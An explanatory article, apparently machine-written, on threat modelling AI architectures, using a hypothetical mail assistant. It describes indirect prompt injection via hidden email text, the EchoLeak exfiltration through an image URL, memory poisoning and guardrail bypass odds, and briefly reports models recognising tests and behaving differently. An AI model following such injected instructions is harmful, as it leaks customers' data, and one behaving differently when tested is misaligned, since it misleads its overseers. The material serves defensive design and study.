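# Threat modelling of AI system architecture at design time, compared with red-teaming, evaluations and production monitoring

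## AI systems as connected components, and three ways to look for threats

Threat modelling means examining a system's design to find ways it could do harm, and deciding what to do about each. The practice developed around conventional software, which mostly responds the same way to the same input. Teams that build products on AI models now use it too, alongside testing, where they run the system and try to make it fail, and production monitoring, where they track what it does once people depend on it. Security specialists disagree about how much to rely on each method. The disagreement is easier to follow with some knowledge of what an AI product consists of, including the large part that is not AI.

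### What surrounds the model

A large language model takes in and produces text, but it cannot open a mailbox or issue a refund on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred experts, therefore distinguishes the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components so that people can use them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, follow a typical request through such a system. A user types something, and a coordinating program, which they call the client, looks up the available tools and assembles a prompt. The system may also add retrieved documents or notes from a memory of earlier sessions. The model returns text that names the tools to run. The client runs them and sends the results to the model in another prompt, and the model writes the reply the user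 reads. The middle steps can repeat many times.

The model never acts directly here. Ordinary code reads its output and carries out the action, so ordinary code can also block that action. All of the model's input arrives as part of one prompt, regardless of who wrote it.

The tools need credentials, the keys or tokens a program uses to prove that it may access a database or mail server. An agent is a system that uses a model to choose and take actions towards a goal. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) states that the privileges an agent gets from these credentials directly determine the risk it can introduce. Some agents also create further agents to handle parts of a task, and some have to wait at set points for a person's approval.

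Microsoft reports in a guide to threat modelling for AI that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries. The guide gives no figures, but an example makes the claim easy to believe.

### A mail assistant

Suppose a company builds an assistant from ordinary components to help its staff with customer correspondence. The assistant reads incoming email and the web pages it fetches, consults a customer database, and keeps a memory. It can send email, fetch web addresses, and change customer records.

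Anyone can email the company or publish a web page, so email and web pages are untrusted sources, meaning inputs whose content an outsider can influence. The assistant's three powers are sensitive actions, which are operations that can cause harm if someone misuses them. The risk of fetching a web address is less obvious than that of the other two, and it arises because an address can carry data. If the assistant requests a page from an attacker's server and the address contains a customer's phone number, the attacker receives that number.

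Now a stranger sends what looks like a product enquiry. It also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to look up the company's largest customers and send their details to an outside address. If the model obeys, the stranger has carried out an indirect prompt injection without logging in to anything. In this kind of attack, a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads as part of its work. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) showed such attacks working against purpose-built applications and real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

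The cause is that language models don't separate instructions from data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model simply predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Programmers can force a database to treat a customer's input purely as data, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever manage the equivalent for a language model.

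A threat is a way someone or something could cause the system to do harm, whether or not it has happened. For example, a stranger's email could make an assistant send out customer data. That threat exists as soon as someone sketches the assistant's design. A vulnerability is a specific weakness in a built system that lets someone carry out the threat. In the finished assistant, the code behind the send-email tool might accept any recipient address. Fixing that code would not remove the threat if the assistant could still leak the data inside a web address.

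Some threats have no attacker. The assistant might mistake a customer's sarcastic remark for agreement, save it to memory, and act on it weeks later by changing the customer's record. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar accident with a meeting summary, which other agents then treat as fact.

Designers usually draw a system as a data flow diagram, which shows its outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. A trust boundary is a line that data or requests cross when they pass between parts the designers trust to different degrees. One such line separates the outside world from the company's mailbox, and another separates the model from the code that holds the database credentials. Designers would also like a boundary within the prompt, between the company's instructions and the stranger's message, but nothing inside the model enforces one.

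That is why Microsoft treats the assembly of the prompt as a security boundary in its own right. It is also why designers reach for deterministic checks, rules that ordinary code enforces and that give the same answer whatever text the model has read. "Send mail only to addresses already in the customer database" would be one. (An attacker who is also a customer would get past it.)

### Three meanings of "threat model"

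People in different corners of AI security and safety use this phrase for different things, and they can easily talk past one another.

Software security engineers use "threat modelling" to mean analysing a design, which is the meaning that applies to a product's architecture. *What is threat modeling?*, part of the Threat Modeling Manifesto by fifteen practitioners, defines the activity as analysing representations of a system to identify concerns about its security and privacy. The resulting threat model records the system's parts and connections, what could go wrong at each, and what the team does about it. A threat model of the mail assistant would cover the memory and the database as well as the mailbox.

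People who run attack tests use "threat model" more narrowly, to mean the assumptions about the attacker that set the scope of the test. In the testing process in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the "threat model" step is where testers define what the attacker is after and whether the attacker can only type as a user or can also plant text in a tool's output or write to memory. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the threat model also determines what counts as a failure. One of its examples, which closely resembles the mail assistant, is an office assistant that reads and sends email and has access to private data that attackers want. CSET points out that a test built on those assumptions does not fully represent the risk of the same assistant destroying infrastructure on its own while working for a well-meaning user.

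In frontier AI safety, which deals with the most capable models, a threat model is a pathway from a model to a catastrophe, such as a low-skilled group building a chemical weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Google and OpenAI, says that developers adapted threat modelling from cyber security and national security. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the common cases as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses workshops with experts to produce such threat scenarios and then designs assessments around them.

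These exercises are mainly about what a model can do and who might exploit it, although Meta also assesses its models together with the tools it plans to deploy them with. A mention of threat modelling in a developer's safety framework does not necessarily mean that anyone has drawn the trust boundaries of the developer's products.

### What each approach examines

Threat modelling, as engineers use the term, examines a description of a system. The Threat Modeling Manifesto reduces it to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the job was good enough. A team can begin once it has a sketch of the mail assistant, and SAFECode's *Threat Modeling at Scale* (2023) says the work is most effective in the design phase. The process produces a threat model and usually, according to OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, a prioritised list of improvements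 to the concept, requirements, design or implementation. Microsoft warns that the analysis only works when it follows the system as it actually operates, not the simplified version in the design documents. A team that starts early has only those documents, so it has to revisit the analysis later.

Evaluations and red-teaming both test behaviour. An evaluation is a repeatable set of tests that scores how a model or system behaves. In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and try to make a running system fail, adapting as they go. Testers can start on the model alone before the mail assistant exists, but testing the assistant itself requires at least a working prototype with its tools attached. The results are logs of prompts and responses, plus summary figures such as the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal. If testers send the assistant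 200 hostile emails and six extract customer data, the rate is 3%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends turning every attack testers discover into an automated test for later versions to pass.

Production monitoring examines what a deployed system does in order to detect harm and respond to it. It cannot start until real mail arrives, although a small pilot is enough. Developers have to plan for it well before that, because if the assistant doesn't record which web page the model read before sending a message, investigators can't recover that fact afterwards. David C suggests logging tool use and perhaps the model's full input and output, and notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. Monitoring produces alerts and, after an incident, a reconstruction of what happened. Zhang and colleagues want that reconstruction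 to identify the root cause so that the operator can, for example, switch off an exposed interface or roll back a model. Only monitoring gives direct evidence of what real attackers do to the deployed system, but by then they can already do damage.

### Where people disagree

Hardly anyone proposes dropping any of the three. The Australian Cyber Security Centre co-wrote guidance with the US cyber security agency, CISA (2026), and four other agencies, released on 1 May. It recommends threat modelling, evaluations whose scenarios come from threat models, red-teaming and continuous monitoring. Microsoft likewise tells teams to document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions during design, then use logs to refine their protections. People disagree about which should come first, which deserves most of the effort, and which should count as grounds for releasing a product.

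David C puts design first. There is always a chance that a model will follow a stranger's instructions, so the team needs to work out what those instructions could cause, and can use deterministic safeguards to limit it. Some risk, called residual risk, will remain after the chosen protections are in place. If the system cannot tolerate that risk, David C says, it may not be a good use for a language model. On that view, a team could rightly cancel the mail assistant before testing it.

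Release decisions for the models themselves rely more on tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations. This makes sense because tests can measure how often a given model obeys hidden text, which a diagram cannot show, and a red team can tailor its attacks to the particular system.

Zhang and colleagues put monitoring first. They regard failures and compromises as normal operating conditions and name the lack of system-level monitoring, ahead of shortfalls in model capability, as the primary barrier to trustworthy deployment. They consider red-teaming necessary but episodic and limited to attacks that someone imagined beforehand. Their objection also applies to design analysis, though they don't take it that far. If the threat model leaves out the mail assistant's memory, tests based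 on it will probably leave out the memory too.

Much depends on the coverage of threat models, meaning the share of known threats that a method finds. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* warns that STRIDE, a widely used checklist of threat categories, may miss important design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch. Design analysis that misses few threats can reasonably direct all later testing and monitoring, but if it misses many, a team that relies on it will test and monitor the wrong places.

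It also matters whether tests predict the failures of the assembled system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that test conditions differ from real use, that models increasingly recognise some tests and behave differently in them, and that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that a system that passes at launch may fail after a model upgrade. A 3% attack success rate for the mail assistant is useful to its owners only if it helps them predict how often attacks will succeed later, when the attackers and the model may have changed.

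The last question is which risks only one approach can find. If design review, red-teaming and monitoring mostly find the same problems, a company can choose the cheapest and do it well. But if some risks are visible only in the design, only under attack, or only in months of real correspondence, cutting back on any of the three approaches leaves some risks in place, however well the company does the other two.

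## How a threat model of an AI architecture is made

Adam Shostack, a security engineer who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft and later co-wrote the Threat Modeling Manifesto, popularised the Manifesto's four questions, which also set the order of work. The first question is what the team is working on. To answer it, the team lists what it has to protect, draws the system and marks where trust changes. The team then asks what can go wrong. The third question is what to do about it, which takes more effort to answer than one might expect because the team has to rank the threats before it can tell which ones deserve money. The last question is whether the job was good enough, and nobody can judge that later unless the team has written down its assumptions. The mail assistant is small enough to illustrate all of these steps.

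### What the team is working on

In *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (February 2026), Microsoft advises teams to start with assets, the things worth protecting, before considering attacks. The mail assistant's obvious assets are the customer database and the credentials. Teams can more easily overlook the accuracy of the customer records, the company's own instructions to the model, and the trust of people who receive mail from the company's address. Microsoft thinks teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, although failures there do the most lasting damage. It also wants teams to write down what the system should never do. For the mail assistant, that list might start with never sending one customer's details to another and never changing a customer's bank details because of a request in an email.

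Then someone draws the data flow diagram. By convention, rectangles stand for outside parties, circles for processes, pairs of parallel lines for data stores, and arrows for flows. The outside parties here are the people who write to the company, the owners of websites, the staff who use the assistant and, if another firm hosts the model, that firm. The processes are the client (the coordinating program that assembles prompts and runs tools), the model, and the code behind each of the three tools. The stores are the mailbox, the customer database, the memory and the logs. The logs are easy to leave off because they don't seem like part of the product, but they will contain copies of customers' emails. Each arrow needs a label with what moves along it and who could have written it.

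Dashed lines mark the trust boundaries. The lines around the mailbox and around the code that holds the credentials are familiar from ordinary software. Memory needs a less familiar line, inside the store itself, between one employee's work and another's. Schneider warns in *Every Component Passed Review So How Did the Agent Exfiltrate Everything?* that a summary the assistant writes for one employee on Tuesday can end up in another employee's prompt on Friday.

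A larger system needs more boundaries. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) drew eight in their model of a healthcare assistant that gives medical guidance, consults patients' records and calls outside services such as translators. The boundaries surround the user, the healthcare platform with its records, the outside resources, the coordinating program (which they call the orchestrator), the exchange with the language model, external communication, management of the language model, and the logs. They treated every flow across a boundary as a possible attack path and assumed that flows inside a boundary were safe.

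Under that assumption, where the designers draw the boundaries strongly affects which flows they examine. For example, if the mail assistant's designers put the memory and the prompt assembly inside one boundary, they will stop examining the flow that carries last week's email into today's prompt.

### STRIDE, one part at a time

STRIDE takes its name from six kinds of threat:

- **Spoofing**: someone pretends to be another person or program.
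- **Tampering**: someone alters data or code without permission.
- **Repudiation**: someone can deny an action because no reliable record of it exists.
- **Information disclosure**: data reaches people who should not have it.
- **Denial of service**: the system becomes unavailable to the people who need it.
- **Elevation of privilege**: someone gains powers that nobody granted them.

The team checks each element of the diagram against the six threat categories. Some categories make little sense for some elements, so practitioners usually check outside parties only for spoofing and repudiation, data stores mainly for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes for all six.

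A stranger emailing the company may pass as an established customer, because anyone can forge the sender's name on an email. A real customer may also ask for a new delivery address and later deny it. If the company kept the changed record but not the email requesting the change, it cannot settle the dispute.

The memory is a data store. A stranger without access to the company's computers can tamper with it by sending an email that leads the model to save a false note. A true note can also appear in the wrong place, such as a reply to a competitor of the customer it concerns. A sender who gets the model to save hundreds of worthless notes may crowd out the useful ones, which is a modest form of denial of service.

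All six types of threat apply to the client. Another program on the company's network could pose as the mailbox and feed it messages (spoofing), or an employee could secretly edit the company's standing instructions to the model (tampering). If the client logs the tools it ran but not the text that led the model to request them, nobody can establish who caused an action (repudiation). A poorly written error message could copy a database password into the prompt (information disclosure). An email might make the assistant call tools endlessly (denial of service). A stranger with no account at the company can use the client's database credentials through the model (elevation of privilege).

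Much of this would apply to any office software, and a team that skipped it to focus on unusual AI attacks would leave ordinary vulnerabilities open. Indirect prompt injection is listed above as elevation of privilege, but it could equally be classed as tampering with the prompt, or by the harm that results. The choice of category matters little as long as somebody records the threat.

Analysing one element at a time causes a worse problem. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, illustrates it with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated in 2025. They wrote an email containing invisible instructions. When the user later asked Copilot to summarise recent mail, the model followed the instructions and added to its reply an image whose web address contained private text. The user's browser sent that text to the attacker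 when it loaded the image.

Schneider goes through the components as a reviewer might. The mailbox authenticates its users, the retrieval step filters what it fetches, access controls protect the model, and the tools check permissions. Every component passes, but Schneider says a reviewer who applied STRIDE to the whole attack path would have seen the leak. STRIDE's six categories were adequate, but the review applied them to each component separately. This is Schneider's reconstruction of a typical review, not a record of a real one, so it isn't evidence of how often reviewers miss such attacks.

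### Following the paths

A data flow diagram is a graph, a set of points connected by arrows, so a team can trace routes on it almost mechanically. The team marks the untrusted sources and the sensitive actions, then lists every route from a source through the model to an action.

The mail assistant has two untrusted sources, email and web pages, and three sensitive actions: sending email, fetching a web address and changing a record. All the text goes into one prompt, and the model can request any tool, so text from either source can lead to any of the actions. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 direct paths. The memory adds six delayed paths, for a total of twelve, because an email or web page can lead the model to save a note, which can return in a later prompt and lead to any of the three actions.

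More generally, with *s* sources, *a* actions and *m* stores that the model can both write to and read from, the number of paths is *s* × *a* × (1 + *m*), leaving out routes that pass through more than one store. This formula also gives the number of paths a proposed feature would add. A tool for issuing refunds would add four paths to the mail assistant's twelve, and a third untrusted source, such as a shared document folder, would add six. The customer database may also be a second store. If its records have a free-text notes field, the assistant can copy a stranger's sentence into it and read it back later, which raises the original twelve paths to eighteen.

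Accidents travel along the same routes. The misread sarcastic remark, for instance, follows the delayed path from email through memory to the customer's record.

The list also shows what a change to the design would achieve.

| Change to the design | Direct paths left | Delayed paths left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Remove the memory | 6 | 0 |
| Code refuses to save notes from any session in which the model has read outside text | 6 | 0 |
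| Remove the tool that sends email | 4 | 4 |
| Remove the tool that fetches web addresses | 2 | 2 |
| Code fetches only exact addresses of the company's own pages, from a list that staff keep | 2 | 2 |

Removing the fetch tool has the largest effect because the tool is both a sensitive action and the only way web pages enter the system. The change in the last row achieves the same reduction with a deterministic check and keeps some of the tool's usefulness. Outsiders cannot write the company's pages, and the model cannot add a customer's phone number to an address that must match the list exactly.

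Other protections don't reduce the number of paths on the list. The rule that limits mail to addresses in the customer database doesn't stop a hostile customer, so the paths that end in sending stay on the list with a note. Paths also stay when a filter uses another model to spot hidden instructions, or when a person approves each message, because these checks may stop many attacks but don't give the same answer every time. Design rules that remove whole groups of paths at once build on this kind of reasoning.

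The twelve paths do not all carry the same risk. Sending or fetching leaks customer data only if the model can access that data, while a path that ends in a changed record does not require a way to send data outside the company. The team can use the count to decide where to look and to estimate how much checking a new feature will require.

### Lists and layers made for AI

To trace paths, someone has to imagine what an attacker would do at each step. Several published aids help with this, but they are easy to confuse because people call nearly all of them frameworks.

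MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It has sixteen tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different stages, such as getting in, staying in or carrying data out. Each tactic includes techniques, the particular ways of achieving it. Fourteen of the tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack tailored to it, are specific to AI. On this view, an attack on an AI product is mostly a familiar kind of intrusion with some new steps.

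MITRE labels techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realised, so a team short of time can start with those that attackers have already used. The catalogue grows quickly, so a threat model based on last year's copy will have gaps. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a single phase of work with companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them about agents and language models. They also report a move to monthly releases.

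OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes ranked lists of risks. Its Top 10 for language model applications starts with prompt injection. A separate Top 10 for agents covers attackers redirecting the agent's goal, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, failures that spread from one agent to others, exploitation of people's trust in the agent, and rogue agents. The lists are short enough to read aloud in a meeting, and they give people common names for what they find. But as Schneider remarks, they don't show a team where in its own system to look.

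*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) addresses that with the MAESTRO method, which divides an agent system into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of users and other agents. The team looks for threats in each layer and then for threats that cross layers. On the mail assistant, this would reveal threats that the path count ignores. Threats in the evaluation and observability layer, for example, include logs that leak sensitive information and attackers who feed false data to the monitoring tools.

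Huang argues that STRIDE lacks the scope for AI-specific threats such as poisoned training data, which seems only partly right. Poisoning is tampering with training data, and several of the threats in Huang's layers are disclosure, denial of service or repudiation under their usual names. The layers add a longer list of places to apply STRIDE's categories, including some that a team diagramming its own product would probably leave out.

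Schneider's method instead starts from how an attack moves through the system. It divides the system into five zones: input, planning, tools, memory, and communication between agents. The team traces an attack through these zones, asking at each step what could go wrong and what happens if the protection fails. The mail assistant is a single agent, so its fifth zone is empty.

Schneider looks for attacks worth walking through by borrowing the user-story format, which product teams use to describe what customers want. A story for the mail assistant might read, "As a supplier with a grudge, I want the assistant to remember a false delivery address so that a rival's goods go astray." Schneider thinks a story without a plausible attacker is usually just a worry. Schneider recommends using zones to discover attacks, OWASP's lists to label them, and MAESTRO's layers to check for forgotten parts.

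This work takes skilled people a lot of time, which makes it attractive to automate. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produces a threat model from a diagram of the architecture. It adds a seventh category, A, to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents. Three image-reading models separately list the threats they find at each component, and a language model reconciles the lists into one threat model. The researchers trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams with the threats already marked. Before this training, one of them found only prompt injection in an example diagram, at the component that processes prompts. Afterwards it also flagged poisoned context and unsafe use of tools.

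These are examples, and Bandara and colleagues do not report what share of known threats the system finds. The design may also miss attacks that span several components, because ASTRIDE attaches each threat to a component, and in EchoLeak every component looked fine. A seventh category ensures that somebody considers prompt injection, but it does not by itself lead anyone to trace the attack from the email to the memory to the outgoing message a week later.

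### Hazards that need no attacker

Most of these aids assume that someone is trying to cause harm. Engineers in aviation, rail and car-making use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which makes no such assumption. Its premise is that harm results from inadequate control over a process, which can happen even when every part works as intended.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. The analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to those losses. Then they draw a diagram of who controls what, including the commands sent down and the feedback sent back. Next, they work out how each command could become unsafe. Finally, they look for the causes of those unsafe commands.

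Suppose the company requires an employee to approve each message before the assistant sends it. The employee is the controller, approval is the command, and the draft on the screen is the feedback. STPA has four types of unsafe control action, and each gives a different failure:

- **The employee doesn't give the approval.** A correct warning about a faulty product sits in the queue over a long weekend, and customers go on using the product.
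- **The employee gives it, and it causes the hazard.** The message contains another customer's order history.
- **It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** The employee approves a draft, and the assistant then adds an attachment before sending it.
- **It lasts too long or ends too soon.** The employee ticks "approve similar messages" for a busy afternoon, and the permission is still in force a month later.

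The last stage is to ask why each failure could happen. An employee might approve the wrong order history because the screen shows the text of the message but not its attachments, or because the previous two hundred drafts were fine. Both causes suggest changes to the design. If an attachment is added after approval, a deterministic check can catch it, since code can refuse to send anything that differs from what the employee approved. A path diagram would have shown "human approval" as a single box, which could make the step look more reliable than it is.

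In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic frontier AI developer. They found that delays, unclear responsibilities and gradual erosion of safeguards can create hazards that tests of the model alone may miss. They also say that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures from the same material and identify different hazards. Analysts using STPA still have to make these judgements, but the method makes them visible.

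The method can take months of work. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They judged that knowing at the start about the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### Ranking threats with attack trees

By now the team has far more threats than it can deal with, and they come at different levels of detail. "Tampering with memory" is one step, while "a stranger obtains customer data" is the end of a story. An attack tree puts the steps in order. The attacker's goal is at the root, and the branches show what the attacker needs, either all of several things or any one of them. A small tree for the mail assistant looks like this:

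- Goal: a stranger obtains customer data. This needs all of the following:
  - Hidden instructions reach the model, by any one of: an email, a web page, a saved note
  - The model follows them
  - The model can query the customer database
  - The data gets out, by either of: a sent email, a fetched web address

Even without numbers, the tree shows that blocking any one of the four main branches stops the attack, while blocking a single alternative within a branch, such as the sent email, leaves the attacker with another.

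Nagaraja and Bahsi used trees of this kind to rank the threats to their healthcare assistant. They had already applied STRIDE to every element of the diagram and combined entries from ATLAS and OWASP's list with conventional attacks. They then chose three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and cutting off access to them. They worked out the tree for the first goal in detail, with five main branches: prompt injection, mismanaged sessions, errors in the orchestrator, tampering with the model, and interception of the user's web traffic.

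They scored each harmful outcome from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplied the two scores. They based the likelihood score mainly on how much medical knowledge and technical skill an attacker would need to take the easiest route to the outcome.

| Outcome | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendation | 4 | 4 | 16 |
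| Unauthorised procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The two highest scores are for prompt injection, because an attacker can type a misleading instruction without medical training or special access. Nagaraja and Bahsi assigned the scores using their own judgement and left checking by clinicians and security experts to later work. The tree includes a reason for each score, so if the hospital makes the prompt harder to abuse, anyone can see which route becomes the easiest and adjust the score.

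The same two researchers tried to make the numbers less personal in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), by Nagaraja and Bahsi. They took them from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which security teams use to grade known flaws in software. Its exploitability score, *E*, measures how easy an attack is:

*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

The four factors measure how close the attacker has to get (attack vector), how difficult the conditions are (attack complexity), what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a legitimate user has to do something. The factors are smaller when the attack is harder, and the highest possible score is 3.89. For each step in a tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi found a similar published vulnerability and used its factors. Where nothing matched, they reasoned by analogy.

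They then combined the scores of the steps, where a higher score means an easier step. If an attacker can choose between steps, the branch gets the highest score among them. If an attacker needs several steps, the branch gets the lowest. If one step has to precede another, the later step counts as difficult unless most of the ways of preparing for it are easy, and the path then gets the lower of the two scores. They counted impact only once, at the goal, so that a long path does not count the same harm several times.

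In the healthcare tree, an attacker needs some control over the model's input before injecting a prompt. The easiest way to get it is to take over a user's computer, which scores 3.89. Hijacking a user's account and acting as a malicious user each score 2.84, intercepting web traffic 2.22 and stealing an access key 2.07. The injection itself also scores 3.89, so the path scores 3.89. Adding 3.60 for impact and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10, which CVSS classes as high.

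Unlike a plain list of threats, the rules show how a defence against one step changes the score for the whole attack path. Stronger authentication cuts the score for hijacking an account from 2.84 to 1.23, but the path's total stays at 7.5 because the attacker can still take over the computer. Protecting the computers instead cuts the score for that step to 2.22. Hijacking an account, at 2.84, is then the easiest way in, and the total falls to 6.5. A company that could afford only one of the two measures would have a reason to choose protecting the computers, at least against this attack.

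These figures call for caution because exploitability is not a probability, and the rule for combined steps gives a path with five hard steps the same score as a path with one. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider alerts, logs and audits valuable but leave them out of the score because they do not make an individual attack harder to carry out. A manager who ranked spending by the score alone would therefore never buy monitoring.

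### Rare events at large scale

Microsoft argues that ranking risks by multiplying impact by likelihood does not work for systems that operate at massive scale. Behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global product. Multiplying a severe impact by a tiny likelihood produces a small number, which people then use as an excuse for doing nothing.

Microsoft would prioritize threats by impact alone and use likelihood to choose the kind of response. For a rare but severe failure, the company might rely on a person to review and escalate cases. Frequent failures need automatic controls because people could not keep up. Every threat gets an explicit plan, even if it is unlikely.

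How much this matters depends on the size of the deployment. A product with three billion interactions a day would show the one-in-a-million behaviour three thousand times a day. If the mail assistant handles 500 messages a day, it would show the behaviour about once every five and a half years.

One could also defend the old formula by changing the unit. If we count expected events per day instead of the chance per interaction, the product is large again and the formula works. This is a good defence for accidents but a weaker one for attacks, because someone who finds the one input in a million will send it again on purpose.

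Ranking the outcomes in the healthcare table by impact alone gives almost the same order, except that the medication and procedure outcomes tie. The methods differ more on rare catastrophes. Multiplying likelihood by impact would give an outcome with likelihood 1 and impact 5 a score of 5, below the mixed-up patient information at 9, whereas Microsoft's method would rank it level with misdiagnosis at the top.

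Practitioners have not settled on either view. The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a ten-phase version of the layered method, still multiplies severity by likelihood, then multiplies by how much of the protection is missing and divides by the cost of adding it. Dividing by cost can lower the priority of an expensive protection even when the harm is grave, which is the kind of result Microsoft is worried about.

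A sensible compromise for the mail assistant would be to address the "never" list first, regardless of likelihood, and rank the rest by estimated frequency.

### Responses and assumptions

A team can respond to a threat by removing the feature, adding a check, limiting the damage, or accepting the risk. Microsoft adds that the team should rethink a feature that nobody can defend without unacceptable harm to the people it affects. With AI systems, Microsoft expects some risk to remain because the model may misread what people intend, and it emphasizes containing the consequences.

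Under the *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, each serious threat should have at least one control that prevents it and one that detects it, and the team should flag any threat that depends on a single control. For the false note in the mail assistant's memory, code could stop the assistant from saving notes from sessions with outside text. An alert could tell staff when a record changes because of an old note, and a history of changes would let them undo it. For the web paths, the company might drop the fetch tool. The threat of a hostile customer getting the assistant to write to other customers may remain. If the company accepts that risk, the threat model should record who accepted it and when they will review it.

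The last thing to write down is what everyone took for granted. The path count for the mail assistant rests on several assumptions:

- Outsiders cannot write to the customer database except through the assistant.
- The records have no free-text field that the model reads back.
- Only two named employees can edit the company's instructions to the model.
- The assistant is a single agent and exchanges no messages with others.

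Each of these assumptions could become false through a minor change that nobody considers a security decision. For example, adding a notes field at a sales manager's request creates six new paths. If the assumption is written in the threat model, whoever adds the field at least has a chance of noticing that it no longer holds.

The written record also helps answer the last of the four questions, whether the job was good enough. The team can check that every path has a response and that the diagram still matches the system. In one phase of the MAESTRO process, reviewers read the source code to see whether each control in the plan exists. They can't find threats missing from the threat model this way. To find those, someone has to compare the threat model with threats that other people found independently, which few teams can do for their own product.

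## The case for settling security in the design

A team with a threat model knows which paths lead from an outsider's text to a sensitive action. Many security specialists think the team should then close the most dangerous paths in the architecture, so that the harm cannot happen however the model behaves. Tests and monitoring would deal with whatever is left. Their argument has three premises:

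1. A language model does not reliably separate instructions from data.
2. Any model that reads untrusted content may therefore act for whoever wrote it.
3. The model's permissions limit the damage it can do, and designers decide those permissions.

If the premises hold, training a model to ignore hidden instructions makes harm less likely, but only the model's permissions limit how much harm it can do. The first premise is largely undisputed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, calls it a basic weakness of current models. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, adds that models are useful because they follow instructions they find in text.

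The history of SQL injection is also an argument for acting early. SQL injection, the database equivalent of prompt injection, caused about a decade of breaches before safer defaults spread. David C warns that prompt injection may repeat that history if developers build models into most applications without planning for it.

### The confused deputy

The second premise has a precedent much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at a company that rented out computer time. Users could name a file where the compiler should write debugging information. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing file. One user, who had no authority over the billing file, gave its name, and the compiler overwrote it.

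Hardy saw the problem as the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to keep them apart. He proposed replacing file names with capabilities. A capability is a token that identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. Users would have no capability for the billing file, so they could not make the compiler overwrite it.

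The mail assistant is in a similar position because it holds the company's database credentials and reads text from strangers. In the December 2025 article, David C describes prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers could fix Hardy's compiler by making its code specify which authority it was using for each file, but no such fix is possible inside a model that cannot tell the company's text from a stranger's. David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools.

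### Why filters don't settle it

A company might instead try to catch hostile emails before the model reads them. Vendors sell "guardrails" for this purpose, usually classifiers or other models that screen text. Willison says vendors tend to promise that these products catch 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. If each differently worded email had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent fourteen would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

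Brauchler, in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, accepts guardrails as an extra layer but not as a security boundary, because they only make an attack less likely. Brauchler, who leads AI security work at the consultancy NCC Group, imagines that web developers in 1991 had invented a filter for hostile traffic and then relied on it as their main defence while websites grew into full applications. In Brauchler's view, developers have treated AI this way. (Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have broken twelve published ones, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, recount.)

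Brauchler instead proposes trusting a model exactly as much as its least trusted input. Threat modellers can apply this by replacing every model that reads untrusted data with an attacker and looking at the diagram again. In the mail assistant's diagram, the attacker would then have access to the customer database, a mail account and a web connection from inside the company. Nobody would approve that design just because it included an input filter.

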